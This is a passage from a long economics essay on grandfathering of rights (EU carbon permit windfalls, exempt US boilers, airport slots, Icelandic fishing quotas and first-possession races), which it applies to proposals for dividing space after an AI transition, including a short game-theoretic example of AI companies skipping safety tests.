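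STEAG and Vattenfall Europe would have lost money if they had had to buy their permits, because STEAG generated all its electricity from coal and Vattenfall Europe relied heavily on brown coal, which emits even more. E.ON and EDF, which had many nuclear power stations, would have gained even if they had bought theirs. In the competitive version of the model, every company came out ahead once it received its free permits. Grandfathering therefore compensated the companies that would have lost money, but it also paid those that needed no compensation.

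Britain's power stations emitted 157 million tonnes a year and received free permits for 134 million. A consultancy's report to the government put their extra profit at £800 million a year. It also estimated that the industry as a whole would have broken even with only 45 million free permits, or 29 per cent of its emissions. By that estimate, two thirds of the free permits were more than the industry needed to cover its losses.

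Producers received the money gradually. Another consultancy, Frontier Economics, put the windfall of the four largest Dutch producers at only €19 million in 2005, because it assumed they had sold 90 per cent of that year's electricity in advance, mostly before permits became expensive. Sijm and his co-authors thought €300 million to €600 million was more typical for the Dutch power industry once old contracts had run out. Frontier had also assumed the four companies were short of permits. Official figures later showed a small surplus, which added at least €50 million to its estimate.

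### Steel, cement and refineries

Europe has since made most power companies buy their permits, but it kept giving them free to heavy industry, which competes with imports and might move abroad. A steelmaker can't raise its prices as freely as a power company, so its windfall ought to be smaller relative to its emissions. The best-known estimate is still large. *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS 2008-2019* (de Bruyn, Juijn and Schep, 2021), written for the Dutch consultancy CE Delft, estimates that fifteen industries in nineteen countries gained between €30 billion and just over €50 billion in twelve years.

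Carbon Market Watch, which campaigns to end free permits, commissioned the study. The group's briefing, *The Phantom Leakage* (2021), mostly quotes the top of the range.

The surplus of free permits is the smallest part of the total and the easiest to check. The fifteen industries received 6,627 million free permits and emitted 6,590 million tonnes, leaving a surplus worth €1.6 billion. Cement makers received 19 per cent more permits than they needed to cover their emissions, a surplus worth about €3.1 billion, while refineries received fewer than they needed. From 2013 the number of free permits a company received depended on its past production, and most companies could choose 2005 to 2007 as the base period, before the financial crisis cut demand. Some therefore received permits for cement and bricks they no longer made.

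Another €3 billion came from a rule that let companies use cheap foreign carbon credits in place of permits. De Bruyn and colleagues estimate that companies earned the remaining €26 billion to €46 billion by charging customers for permits the companies had received free. Nobody can observe this directly, so the estimate relies on assumptions, based on earlier research, about how much of the permit price companies passed on to customers. It also subtracts an allowance for customers lost to imports. The result is €4 to €7 per tonne emitted, when a permit cost about €12 on average. This implies that companies kept very roughly a third to three fifths of a permit's value, which is plausible but well below the rates in electricity.

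A company can profit without meaning to. Old, inefficient plants receive free permits for less than half their emissions and have to buy the rest, so they need a higher price for their product to stay open. When these plants set the market price, every cleaner competitor gets the higher price too. Airlines, by contrast, had to buy so many permits that they ended up €150 million worse off.

The study leaves out what companies spent on administration, cutting emissions and more expensive electricity, so its total doesn't show the carbon market's full effect on them. Research based on company accounts has found smaller effects. Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2013) review several such studies in *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk*. One used the balance sheets of more than 2,000 European companies from 2005 to 2008 and found no significant effect on profit margins. Another found that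 the market's first phase reduced profits, although this result may reflect other changes in the same industries.

Share prices, however, suggest that companies gained from free permits. When the price of permits collapsed in April 2006, the shares of companies in the carbon market also fell, especially those of companies that used a lot of carbon or electricity. If permits had been mainly a burden, these shares should have risen. The evidence for a windfall is therefore strong for electricity and fairly good for industry as a whole, but the €50 billion figure is the top of an uncertain range.

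### How few free permits would have been enough

*Impacts of Alternative Emissions Allowance Allocation Methods Under a Federal Cap-and-Trade Program* (Hafstead, Goulder and Dworsky, 2010) modelled a national carbon market in the United States, which Congress was then debating but never created. It estimated how many free permits would keep industries from losing profits. Giving away fewer than 15 per cent of the permits was generally enough.

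The share is so low because customers bear most of the cost. When a government limits emissions, the permits are worth roughly their price times the remaining emissions. Companies lose only the part of that sum they can't recover through higher prices, plus some profit on lost sales. If the government gives them all the permits, they also receive the part their customers pay.

Governments may care more about jobs than about profits. A company that loses money on permits may still not want to leave Europe, so keeping it there might take even fewer free permits than protecting its profits. Martin and colleagues tested this in 2009 by telephoning managers at 761 manufacturing firms in six European countries. They asked whether carbon pricing would force the firm to move production abroad or close, and how the answer would change if the firm got free permits for 80 per cent of its emissions.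 Interviewers scored each answer from 1 (no harm) to 5 (complete closure). A score of 3 meant the firm expected to move at least 10 per cent of its production or jobs.

The average score was only 1.87, or 2.14 among firms already in the carbon market. The researchers converted the scores into probabilities of leaving and looked for the fewest free permits that would achieve the same result as giving every firm all its permits. They needed 14 per cent of the permits if they measured the risk by the jobs that might be lost, and about 25 per cent if they measured it by the emissions that might move abroad. Under the rules Europe adopted from 2013, 52 per cent of permits in their sample would be free, but 2 per cent would achieve the same result for jobs and 13 per cent for emissions.

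These savings come from giving free permits only where they would stop a firm from leaving. Under the European rules, most of the exempt industries qualified because they traded a lot with the rest of the world, but the interviews showed that this trade was barely related to a firm's risk of leaving. The researchers estimated that governments could raise about €3 billion more a year by exempting these industries only if they were also at least moderately carbon-intensive.

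The precise percentages are uncertain because they depend on what managers said about a hypothetical situation and on the probabilities the researchers chose, such as 10 per cent for a score of 3. A government would also struggle to find out which firms would respond to free permits, since every firm would have a reason to say that it would. But that same reason probably led managers to exaggerate the danger in their interviews, which would make the true need for free permits even smaller.

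### Where free permits bring no windfall

Many people felt cheated when power companies charged them for permits the companies had received for free. The legal economist Edwin Woerdman and his colleagues have defended the companies' reasoning, arguing that a company that uses a permit gives up the money it could have made by selling it. The higher price is also useful because it gives customers a reason to use less electricity and choose cleaner suppliers. This defence seems right about the pricing, but it doesn't justify giving the permits away. If the government had auctioned them, customers would have paid about the same for electricity, and the government could have returned the auction revenue to them.

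Some governments don't let prices rise in this way. Where a regulator lets a power company charge only what it has spent, a free permit adds nothing to the bill. In the worked example, the company with 90 per cent of its permits free could add €1.80 per megawatt-hour to its price instead of €14.40. Its customers would benefit from the free permits but have less reason to save electricity, so other firms would have to cut emissions more.

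A government can also reduce pass-through by tying free permits to current output. If a steelworks gets another free permit whenever it makes more steel, it no longer has to give up selling a permit to produce more, so it has less reason to raise its price. The usual windfall arises only when the number of free permits doesn't depend on the holder's later decisions.

*Carbon cost pass-through in industrial sectors* (Neuhoff and Ritz, 2019) lists market structure, international trade and free permits among the main influences on pass-through. In the simplest textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a monopolist passes on only half of an increase in its costs. If foreign producers set the price and pay nothing for carbon, a European firm can't pass on any of its carbon costs. It then needs all its permits free to break even, so grandfathering only compensates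 it for those costs.

Few industries were close to that extreme. Grubb and Neuhoff (2006), in *Allocation and Competitiveness in the EU Emissions Trading Scheme*, calculated how much British industries would lose if they received all their permits free and faced only higher electricity costs. With permits at €15, the loss exceeded 1.5 per cent of value added in only three industries: cement (2.1 per cent), iron and steel (2.7 per cent), and metals such as aluminium (4.4 per cent).

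An industry can also choose between profiting from its free permits and keeping its customers. Britain imported hardly any cement from outside Europe, so its cement makers could have charged customers for the free permits and made a large profit. But Grubb and Neuhoff warned that the higher prices might make it worth shipping cement in from abroad, and the companies would then gradually lose their market.

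Aluminium smelters use so much electricity that they suffered when power companies raised their prices, yet they were outside the carbon market at first and got no permits. Europe gave a windfall to the companies that sold the electricity and nothing to some of the customers who were hurt most. A rule that gives rights to past users of a resource will not compensate anyone whose losses come from something other than their own use of it.

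### A resource that nobody has used

Some of the conditions for a windfall would also hold in space, though perhaps not immediately. A right is worth something only if it is scarce. As long as there are far more asteroids than anyone can mine, the right to an ordinary one may sell for very little. Mines on Earth will also limit what its owner can charge for metal, much as imports limit the price of steel. Once a rule has assigned everything within reach, latecomers can buy only from the owners, who can charge as much as scarcity allows.

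The owners would charge the same price whether or not they had paid for their rights. Someone who received an asteroid for free gives up as much by using its metal as someone who bought one at auction, since both could have sold the metal. Defenders of grandfathering therefore can't promise latecomers cheaper metal or energy in return for giving incumbents space for free.

The comparison fails on compensation. A European power company used to emit carbon without paying, and the new rule ended that, so it had a loss for its free permits to offset. But nobody loses a galaxy when someone else receives it. In the formula, a company breaks even when its free share equals the part of the new cost that it can't pass on. A person who has never used space faces no new cost, so she needs no free share to break even, and everything she receives is a gain. If the asteroids in the earlier example are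 worth $20 trillion and a rule divides them in proportion to wealth, someone with a thousandth of the world's wealth gets $20 billion without having lost anything.

Incumbents could still suffer other losses. For example, cheap platinum from asteroids might ruin the owner of a South African platinum mine. But that would happen no matter who received the asteroids, and governments don't usually compensate a business because a competitor has found a cheaper supply. If they did so here, they could pay the mine's owner what the mine had been worth. That wouldn't justify giving asteroids to incumbents who hadn't been harmed by cheap platinum, such as the owner of a supermarket chain.

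Compensating everyone for their losses would also take only a small share of the resources in space, at least in physical terms. About a billionth of the solar system's energy would replace all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Most of the people who lose heavily would also not be large owners. If machines replace human labour as completely as Trammell and Patel expect, people who live on their wages will lose nearly all their income. A government that wanted to use space to compensate people for the transition would start with them, but dividing space by wealth would give them almost nothing.

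## Whether free rights keep newcomers out

Free permits made many European emitters richer, but a newcomer could still build a power station and buy permits from them. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that when people can trade a right cheaply, it ends up with whoever can earn the most from it, no matter who had it first. Suppose a permit to emit one tonne sells for €25. Before paying for permits, an old plant earns €15 from each tonne it emits, and a new one would earn €40. If the old plant's owner has the permit, they gain €10 by selling it to the newcomer instead of using it. The new plant runs whoever has the permit first, so the first allocation only decides who gets the €25.

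Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins call this the independence property in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (2011). It can fail if trading is expensive, if one holder is large enough to control the price, or if managers don't try to keep costs down. It can also fail if the number of free permits a firm gets depends on what it does later. Hahn and Stavins found support for the property in some real trading systems but not all.

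### Testing the theory

The property is hard to test because governments usually give the most permits to the biggest polluters, which would probably go on polluting heavily anyway. Fowlie and Perloff (2013), in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs*, avoided this problem by studying Los Angeles, where a market for nitrogen oxide permits opened in 1994 with 392 facilities. Officials had randomly assigned each facility to one of two yearly cycles. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports in its summary, *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States*, that facilities in the second cycle had on average 15 per cent more permits than the others in the first six months of each year.

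An ordinary statistical comparison suggested that a facility with 10 per cent more permits emitted 4 to 5 per cent more. When Fowlie and Perloff used only the random differences in permits, they found no significant effect. This was a demanding test because trading in Los Angeles was known to be costly. However, J-PAL cautions that the estimate is too imprecise to rule out every effect large enough to matter.

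Spain's government gave coal-fired power stations free permits based on their past emissions, with a bonus for cleaner plants. The formula divided a plant's past emissions by the square of its emissions per megawatt-hour, so a plant that was 10 per cent cleaner got about 23 per cent more permits for each tonne it used to emit. Reguant and Ellerman (2008), in *Grandfathering and the endowment effect*, found no systematic link between this favourable treatment and plants running on more days than fuel costs, permit prices and electricity prices would predict.

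Zaklan (2023), in *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, studied European power producers that lost free permits when the rules changed. Overall, the producers bought more permits and their emissions didn't depend on the allocation, though small emitters may have been an exception. Coiffard, Deperrois and colleagues (2024), in *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-and-trade" (Zaklan 2023)*, mostly confirmed the overall result but not the exception. But when they redefined which firms the new rules had affected, most of the estimates changed sign.

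This is fairly good evidence that free permits don't change how existing plants operate, but weaker evidence about newcomers, because none of these tests could count plants that were never built. Burtraw and McCormack (2017) note that when incumbents get permits free, firms new to a market may worry that permits won't be available.

Newcomers may also find it harder to borrow. *The Ten-Year Rule* (Åhman, Burtraw and colleagues, 2005) points out that lenders charge less to firms with healthy cash flow, and free permits improve an incumbent's cash flow. In the paper's figures, a typical coal-fired station uses permits worth about €58 million a year. An incumbent that gets them all free is €580 million ahead of an identical newcomer after ten years, before interest. The newcomer may still make a profit, since the price of electricity covers its permits, but the incumbent has far more money to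 invest or to survive a bad year.

The independence property is also less reliable for people than for firms. A firm bases what it will pay for a permit on the profit it expects, while the amount a person will pay for a galaxy depends partly on her wealth.

### Old power stations that escaped the rules

The word "grandfathering" comes from American voting laws that deliberately kept newcomers out. After the Civil War, southern states set up obstacles to voting but exempted men whose grandfathers had been eligible, which in practice meant white men. Environmental law later used the same kind of exemption for existing power stations.

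In 1977 the US Congress required new coal boilers to meet strict limits on sulphur dioxide but exempted existing ones unless their owners substantially modified them. A new boiler effectively needed a scrubber, which removes sulphur from exhaust gas. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler could cost $25 million to $150 million. Lawmakers expected the old boilers to close after about 30 years of service, but more than 40 per cent of those active in 1977 were still running in 2018, according to *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022).

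Some would have lasted that long anyway, so Bialek and colleagues compared exempt boilers with regulated ones, allowing for differences between the boilers and in the other regulations they faced. The exemption raised a boiler's chance of surviving another year by 1.5 percentage points and kept it running for almost 800 extra hours a year. An extra 1.5-point chance of closing each year would remove about a quarter of a fleet within twenty years.

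The researchers estimate that the exemption accounted for 1.6 million of the 5.2 million tons of sulphur dioxide that old boilers emitted in 1998. They put the damage from these extra emissions at $65 billion, or about $40,000 a ton, so the total depends heavily on the price they put on harm to health.

*Plant vintages, grandfathering, and environmental policy* (Heutel, 2010) models how owners would have responded to even stricter standards for new boilers. In the model, owners build fewer boilers, but total emissions do not rise, because most of the boilers they don't build would have burned coal rather than cleaner oil or gas. A rule can therefore keep newcomers out without increasing pollution.

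Owners of exempt plants also had a reason not to improve them, because a major modification would end the exemption. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found some evidence that the risk of losing the exemption reduced investment in old plants. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, conclude that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and can't be justified by fairness. A 30-year limit would have matched what Congress expected in 1977.

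Such exemptions are nevertheless common. Stavins has listed them in American laws on water, waste, cars and buildings. Grist's *moving beyond vintage differentiated regulation* reports that economists have long criticised them for discouraging investment and raising the cost of protecting the environment. Part of their appeal is probably that the owners and workers of an existing power station can lobby against a new cost, while few people will defend a station that hasn't been built.

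The same industry later received free sulphur permits, but Bialek and colleagues think these probably had no effect on when boilers retired. Owners kept receiving permits even after shutting a plant, so they lost none by closing it. An exemption, by contrast, belongs to a particular boiler, and its owner can profit from it only by keeping that boiler running.

### Permits that disappear when a plant closes

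Most European governments gave up this advantage in 2005 by taking back free permits from plants that closed. They didn't want to keep subsidising owners who had stopped producing. But the threat of losing permits gave owners a reason to keep old plants open. Åhman and colleagues illustrate this effect by comparing four kinds of plant. The table shows the cost of a megawatt-hour of electricity from each, in euros, as the owner sees it.

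| Plant | Permits unaffected by closing or opening | Closing forfeits permits | Closing forfeits permits, newcomers get some according to fuel | Closing forfeits permits, all newcomers get the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing coal | 48 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Existing gas | 42 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| New gas | 46 | 46 | 39 | 39 |
| New wind | 41 | 41 | 41 | 34 |

Wind is the cheapest choice once permits count as a cost. But if the owner of an existing coal plant would lose €20 of free permits per megawatt-hour by closing it, keeping it open looks cheapest. Giving newcomers free permits too reduces the existing plant's advantage but doesn't eliminate it. If the number of permits a newcomer gets depends on its fuel, free permits also make a new gas plant look better than a wind farm, which needs no permits and so receives none.

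All 25 countries then in the market held back some free permits in a new-entrant reserve, usually for whoever applied first. The terms varied widely. Germany promised newcomers free permits for up to 14 years, or 18 if they replaced an old plant. Sweden gave new energy plants permits from its reserve only if they produced both heat and power. Finland and Denmark used different assumptions about how much a new plant would run, although their electricity systems are closely connected. A company could therefore choose where to build partly by comparing the free permits each country offered.

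Each government had a reason to be generous, because a new plant brought jobs and taxes to its own country while the distortion affected the whole market. Grubb and Neuhoff wanted one European standard for the reserves, based on a plant's capacity or output rather than its fuel. In 2013 a single European reserve replaced the national ones.

Åhman and colleagues proposed a compromise called the ten-year rule. Each year a plant would receive permits based on its activity ten years earlier. A plant that closed would keep receiving permits for ten more years. A new plant would draw on a reserve for its first ten years and then receive permits under the same rule as other plants. Over time, free permits would move from old plants to newer ones without anyone having to cancel a right suddenly. They also suggested moving gradually to auctions after ten years.

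Delaying the permits works because firms care less about distant rewards. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a permit that arrives in ten years is worth 39 per cent as much as one today, so firms have much less reason to stay open to earn future permits. At 3 per cent it is worth 74 per cent as much, and the delay has far less effect. Owners who expected to live for thousands of years might be even more patient, and a similar rule for space would then need a longer delay.

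### Airport slots

A slot is the right to take off or land at a crowded airport at a certain time. Under a 1993 European regulation, an airline that uses a slot at least 80 per cent of the time in one season can keep it for the same season the next year. Other slots go into a pool, and new entrants have priority for half of them.

Airlines at a full airport such as Heathrow give up so few slots that half the pool may be worth little. The regulation also treats an airline as a new entrant only if it would have fewer than five slots at the airport that day. Each return flight needs two slots, so a newcomer loses its priority after two return flights a day, too few to pose much of a threat to an airline with hundreds of slots.

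The 80 per cent rule is meant to stop airlines from hoarding slots, but airlines can meet it with wasteful flights. In the winter of 2006–07, British Mediterranean Airways flew an empty plane between Heathrow and Cardiff six days a week to keep its Heathrow slots.

Newcomers with enough money can buy slots instead. Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for one pair at Heathrow in 2016. But an airline may refuse to sell to a rival at any price the rival can afford, because it would lose passengers as well as the slot. A company selling emission permits has less reason to refuse, since its rival can buy from thousands of other firms.

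US experience suggests that trading doesn't necessarily help newcomers. In 1986 the government let airlines buy and sell the slots they already held at four crowded airports. The US Government Accountability Office later reported that American Airlines and United Airlines increased their share of the slots at Chicago O'Hare from about two thirds in 1986 to nearly nine tenths a decade later. Other large US airports also became more concentrated over the same period, so slots were probably only part of the cause.

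In 2015 the US Justice Department sued to stop United from acquiring more slots at Newark, saying the airline already held 73 per cent of them and left as many as 82 unused each day. In 2012 the Accountability Office found that the odds of an airline using a plane with fewer than 100 seats were 75 per cent higher at slot-controlled airports than at similar airports without slots. Flying small planes makes poor use of scarce runway space, but it makes sense for an airline that wants to keep its slots and can't fill larger planes.

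### Fishing quotas

Many governments protect fish stocks by setting a total catch and giving boat owners tradable shares of it, usually in proportion to their past catches. In *Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management*, Anderson, Arnason and Libecap (2011) argue that giving out shares this way is better than auctioning them. An auction allocates shares to whoever can earn the most from the fish today, but the value of a fishery also depends on fishers who discover stocks, invest in better methods and work together to protect what they have. They argue that fishers do more of this if they expect to keep the rights that result, and can borrow more cheaply if they haven't had to buy their quotas.

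The point about discovery does favour grandfathering. Much of the rest of the case for it seems to depend on secure, long-lasting rights, which an auction could also provide. Quota holders in New Zealand's southern scallop fishery formed a company in the 1990s that reseeded the beds with young scallops, and they would have had much the same reason to do so if they had bought their quotas. Secure ownership did not prevent the stocks from later collapsing, and the government closed the fishery.

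In 1984 Iceland divided its cod among boats according to their catches in the previous three years. A 1990 law made the quotas tradable and gave them no end date, although it also declared the fish the common property of the nation. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that the state couldn't restrict fishing licences to an established fleet. Parliament then opened licences to any seaworthy Icelandic boat, but they were of little use to newcomers who wanted to catch cod and had no quota.

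Two fishermen, Erlingur Haraldsson and Örn Sveinsson, asked for a quota in 2001, and officials refused. They fished anyway, reported themselves and received heavy fines. They then complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee that they had to pay established holders for access to something that belonged to the whole nation.

In October 2007 a majority of the committee found that Iceland had discriminated against them. It accepted that favouring active fishers might have been reasonable temporarily, but objected that the privilege had become permanent. Original holders who stopped fishing could sell or lease their quotas at market prices, whereas the committee thought unused quotas should return to the state for fair reallocation. It asked Iceland to compensate the two men and review its system. Its findings aren't binding like a court judgment, and several members dissented.

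Iceland kept the quotas. In 2009 it opened a summer season in which small boats can fish near the coast with hand lines without owning quota. Each boat may fish up to twelve days a month, with a daily catch limit. In recent years, these boats have shared an allowance of about 10,000 tonnes of cod, roughly a twentieth of the national catch, and have often used it up by mid-July. A newcomer can therefore start fishing fairly cheaply but can't build a large business this way.

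The state has also tried to collect more of the value of the fish. In 2012 it sharply raised the fee that quota holders pay, and the next government cut it. A law passed in July 2025 based the fee on market prices, starting in 2026. Before that, companies that processed their own catch could report lower prices. The fee gives people without quotas a share of the proceeds through the state budget, but anyone who wants to fish on a large scale still has to buy or lease a quota from an existing holder.

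### When incumbents become entrenched

In *Grandfathering*, Damon, Cole and colleagues (2019) compared cases ranging from long-lived village commons to climate negotiations. They found that favouring existing users can harm sustainability, partly because users who expect this treatment have no reason to cut back early. They also found that it is sometimes the only way to get those users to negotiate. This fits Iceland reasonably well, where quotas restrained fishing but later fishers had to pay for them.

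Whether a rule shuts newcomers out seems to depend more on what holders may do with their rights than on whether they paid for them. The owner of an old boiler couldn't sell its exemption, so the exemption was worth nothing to anyone who wanted to build a cleaner plant. This is a problem for proposals to ban people from selling their shares of space, because someone born after the cut-off date couldn't buy a share even from a holder who wanted to sell.

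A use-it-or-lose-it rule would be worse in space than at Heathrow. An owner might run pointless machines around a star to prove she was using it, and the energy would be gone for good. Without the rule, she could save the star for later, but she could also keep it from others indefinitely. Rights that expire after a fixed period would avoid both problems, as long as they didn't reward holders for using up the resource before the deadline.

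If rights are tradable and never expire, newcomers can get them only if they have something to offer in exchange. A new power company can buy permits with the money its customers pay for electricity, but people who can no longer sell their labour might never be able to afford a galaxy.

Distance would also give each owner market power like that of a dominant airline. There might be millions of galaxy owners, but people born in one galaxy couldn't easily buy energy from another, since the nearest large one might be millions of light-years away. If a single owner held their whole galaxy, they would have to accept that owner's terms, however competitive the original auction had been.

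## How the expected rule changes behaviour beforehand

People would start responding to any of these rules long before they received a galaxy under it, and much of their effort would only change who gets the resources. If a galaxy will belong to whoever reaches it first, rivals will spend more on fast probes. If shares will depend on wealth, people have an extra reason to get rich before the division.

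### Racing for land

Economists often describe such a competition with a model by Gordon Tullock. A number of equal rivals, *n*, spend money to win a prize worth *V*, and each rival's chance of winning equals her share of the total spending. If she spends *x* and the others together spend *y*, her expected gain is:

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

She keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to her expected prize, which happens when *Vy* = (*x* + *y*)². Since the rivals are identical, *y* equals (*n* − 1)*x*, so each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². Their total spending is:

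*V* × (*n* − 1)/*n*

Two rivals for a prize of 100 spend 50 between them. Ten rivals spend 90 between them, or 9 each. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so each gains only 1 on average.

When land goes to whoever arrives first, people often arrive too early. Under the US Homestead Act of 1862, a settler could get 160 acres almost free by living on them and farming them for five years. Suppose a plot will be worth $2,000 when the railway arrives in 1880, but anyone who farms it before then loses $100 a year. Starting in 1880 would be best, but a settler who waits until then will find the plot taken. People therefore move earlier and earlier until their losses use up the gain. At 5 per cent interest, they end up arriving about 14 years too early. Anderson and Hill (1990), in *The Race for Property Rights*, argue that homesteading wasted much of the value of frontier land in this way.

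*The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (Lueck, 1995) shows how first possession can avoid the waste, for instance when one claimant is well ahead of the others. If one settler would lose only $50 a year by farming early, she can arrive just before her rivals would and still keep about $1,000 of the $2,000. Her rivals save their money if they know she will beat them.

Lueck also distinguishes between owning a whole resource and owning only what one takes from it. If people can own the whole resource, they may race to claim it. If they own only what they take, they have a reason to take too much too fast, as fishing crews do without quotas. American space law could create this second problem because it lets companies own the ore they extract but not the asteroid, so two companies on the same asteroid would each want to dig first.

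A rush can also be fairly harmless when nobody knows which claims are best. *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource* studies water rights in the American West, where early claimants had to guess where to divert the rivers. Later claimants could learn from them but had fewer good sites left. According to the study, there is no reason to expect waste in such a rush, provided that people respect each other's claims.

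The legal scholar Richard Epstein defends first possession as simpler and more reliable than its rivals. Haddock replies in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* that any rule with a single criterion can identify a unique owner. An auction is one such rule, and the money bidders pay is transferred rather than used up.

### Racing through space

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, predicts how interstellar colonists would behave if nobody could enforce property rights over unsettled star systems and each system went to whoever landed first. Colonists would stop at a star, build more probes and send them onwards. Anyone who spent resources on something other than expansion would fall behind, so after enough generations the colonists at the frontier would be those who travelled at the highest speed they could sustain. At that speed, a colony might launch many probes, but on average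 only one would survive to found another colony.

This selection takes many generations, but Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, notes that probes sent directly to distant galaxies would need only a few, which leaves less time for selection to work. A race could still consume a lot of matter. In his simplest model, where a group can turn matter entirely into energy, launching probes at 80 per cent of the speed of light uses up 40 per cent of the matter devoted to the project. Reaching 99 per cent of light speed uses up 86 per cent, and reaching 99.9 per cent uses up more than 95 per cent.

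That last increase in speed would bring a probe to a galaxy a billion light-years away roughly nine million years sooner. Arriving earlier makes little difference to how much anyone can do with the galaxy, because its longest-lived stars will shine for trillions of years, but it could decide who owns it. Forethought acknowledges in its nightwatchman essay that the total waste from a race is less clear, because a few probes that copy themselves on arrival might need very little matter. The essay proposes that AI enforcers stop any launch that breaks agreed limits on racing.

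Racers might also have reason to wait. Over a billion light-years, a probe faster by a billionth of the speed of light can leave almost a year later and still arrive first. In Sandberg's model, a group with more resources can beat every probe its rival sends, so the weaker group gains nothing from an open race. It may therefore try to launch early and in secret.

Collins (2008), in *Efficient Allocation of Real Property Rights on the Planet Mars*, worries that first possession would draw money into getting to Mars quickly and away from technology that could develop the planet better later. He considers auctioning the land before anyone arrives, but objects that bidders would then have less money left to reach Mars. This objection seems weak, since whoever receives the payment can still spend it, while the extra resources used to hurry a mission can't be recovered.

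Collins prefers to let the first arrivals claim only the land within, say, 100 kilometres of where they touch down. Mars has room for about 4,600 claims of that size. Companies would still race for the best sites, but the losers could land somewhere else.

The prospect of owning something in space can also encourage useful work. The US Council of Economic Advisers (2021) estimated that private investment in space could double within eight years because of presidential actions and other improvements in property rights. A company that builds a rocket to get somewhere first can later carry other people's cargo, although money spent on winning the race would count as wasted under Tullock's formula.

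### Inflating the record

Under grandfathering, people can compete for larger shares by changing the record that will determine them. A company can't change its emissions in a base year that is already over. But if the government may later move the base year forward, every tonne the company emits now could earn it free permits. Germany generally based its first round of European permits on emissions in 2000–2002. For many industrial plants, it based the second round on 2000–2005, which included the carbon market's first year.

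In *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances* (2005), Christoph Böhringer and Andreas Lange found that moving the base year need not cause harm in a closed market with a fixed cap. Suppose permits cost €25, and emitting an extra tonne now will earn a company future permits worth €10 today. Every company would like to emit more, but the cap stops total emissions from rising, so the permit price goes up to €35. After the €10 reward, emitting a tonne still costs €25, so the same companies make the same cuts.

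If companies can buy permits from a larger outside market, the price may stay at €25. Emitting a tonne then costs them only €15 after the reward, so they cut their own emissions too little. Even in a closed market, a formula that rewards a tonne differently by fuel or country would distort companies' choices.

European cement makers later had a more direct reason to inflate their output. From 2013, a plant whose output fell below half its historical level lost half its free permits. A plant that used to make a million tonnes of clinker, the main ingredient of cement, would lose roughly 380,000 permits, worth about €2.7 million at €7 each. *EU ETS, Free Allocations, and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) found that companies raised output at some plants to stay above the threshold.

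American fishery managers try to prevent similar behaviour by announcing a "control date" when they start to consider limiting access. They warn that catches after that date may not count towards a share. But the notice doesn't bind the managers, so a boat owner may still fish harder in the hope that they will choose a later date.

### Filing for orbits

Satellite operators already compete by filing paperwork. Apart from the positions reserved for each country, the ITU generally gives priority to whichever government files first on behalf of its companies, and later filers must avoid interfering with earlier ones. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) describes "paper satellites", filings for positions above the equator by people with no real plan or ability to launch anything. Filers can use these claims to block competitors, or can sell or lease the claims to them. Tonga, which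 had no satellites, filed for 16 positions in the late 1980s and kept six after others objected.

Filings have since become much larger. In December 2025, China filed plans for about 200,000 satellites, nearly all of them in two constellations of almost 97,000 each. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. By July, according to Phenomenal World, only about 16,200 satellites were operating in low orbit, and about 65 per cent of them belonged to SpaceX's Starlink network.

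In 2019, ITU members adopted milestones to discourage empty claims to low orbits. The operator of a large constellation has seven years from filing to start using its first satellite. After those seven years, it has two years to launch 10 per cent of the constellation, five to launch half and seven to launch all of it. If it falls behind, it loses the right to some of the satellites it hasn't launched. For the two large Chinese constellations, the 10 per cent milestone would require launching about 19,000 satellites by the end of 2034, more than all operators now have in low orbit. The American regulator normally requires half of a constellation within six years of approval and the rest within nine, but SpaceX asked it to waive those deadlines.

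These rules make it harder to keep an empty claim forever, although a single satellite is enough to hold one for the first seven years. They also encourage companies to launch satellites before there is enough demand, much as the Homestead Act made settlers farm too early. A yearly fee for each planned satellite would discourage empty claims without requiring anyone to launch.

### Competing for position before the transition

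The AI Futures Project warns in its supplement on space governance that if people expect bargaining power to determine their share of the future, they will compete for position during the AI transition instead of cooperating to reduce its risks.

The LessWrong critic of the *AI 2040* epilogue similarly argues that people who expect to keep whatever wealth they hold when AGI arrives have a reason to make reckless bets and to oppose safety measures that might delay their gains. Scott Alexander explains the reasoning in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*: if everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, all fortunes will grow at the same rate, so the ranking at the transition will last. The critic takes talk of escaping the "permanent underclass" as a sign of such reckless competition. This is weak evidence, since people who repeat the phrase may just buy shares rather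 than do anything dangerous.

The danger comes mainly from people who can affect how fast and how carefully companies build AI. Suppose two companies are equally likely to finish first, and the winner gets all of space. Skipping a safety test could raise one company's chance of winning to 60 per cent but would add a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that left nothing for anyone. If only that company skips the test, its expected share rises from 50 to 57 per cent. If both skip it, their chances of winning are equal again, and each company's expected share falls to about 45 per cent.

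Each company does better by skipping the test whatever the other does, so both skip it and end up worse off than if both had run it. If a rule guaranteed each company half of space no matter who finished first, skipping the test would lower a company's expected share to 47.5 per cent, so neither would skip it to get a larger share.

Finishing first would still bring profits and power on Earth, so guaranteed shares of space would remove only one motive among several. That motive is probably weak today, because few people expect to own a galaxy, but it would become stronger if people began to take a division of space seriously. Tullock's formula is a poor guide to how much money they would then spend, since nobody can borrow as much as a galaxy is worth. However, limits on borrowing would not stop a company from risking other people's lives to finish first.

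### Announcing a rule early

The table compares first possession, the default, with the four proposed ways of dividing space. The last column shows what would change if people learned of the rule only after the cut-off date.

| Expected rule | What people could gain from beforehand | Effect of a past cut-off date |
|---|---|---|
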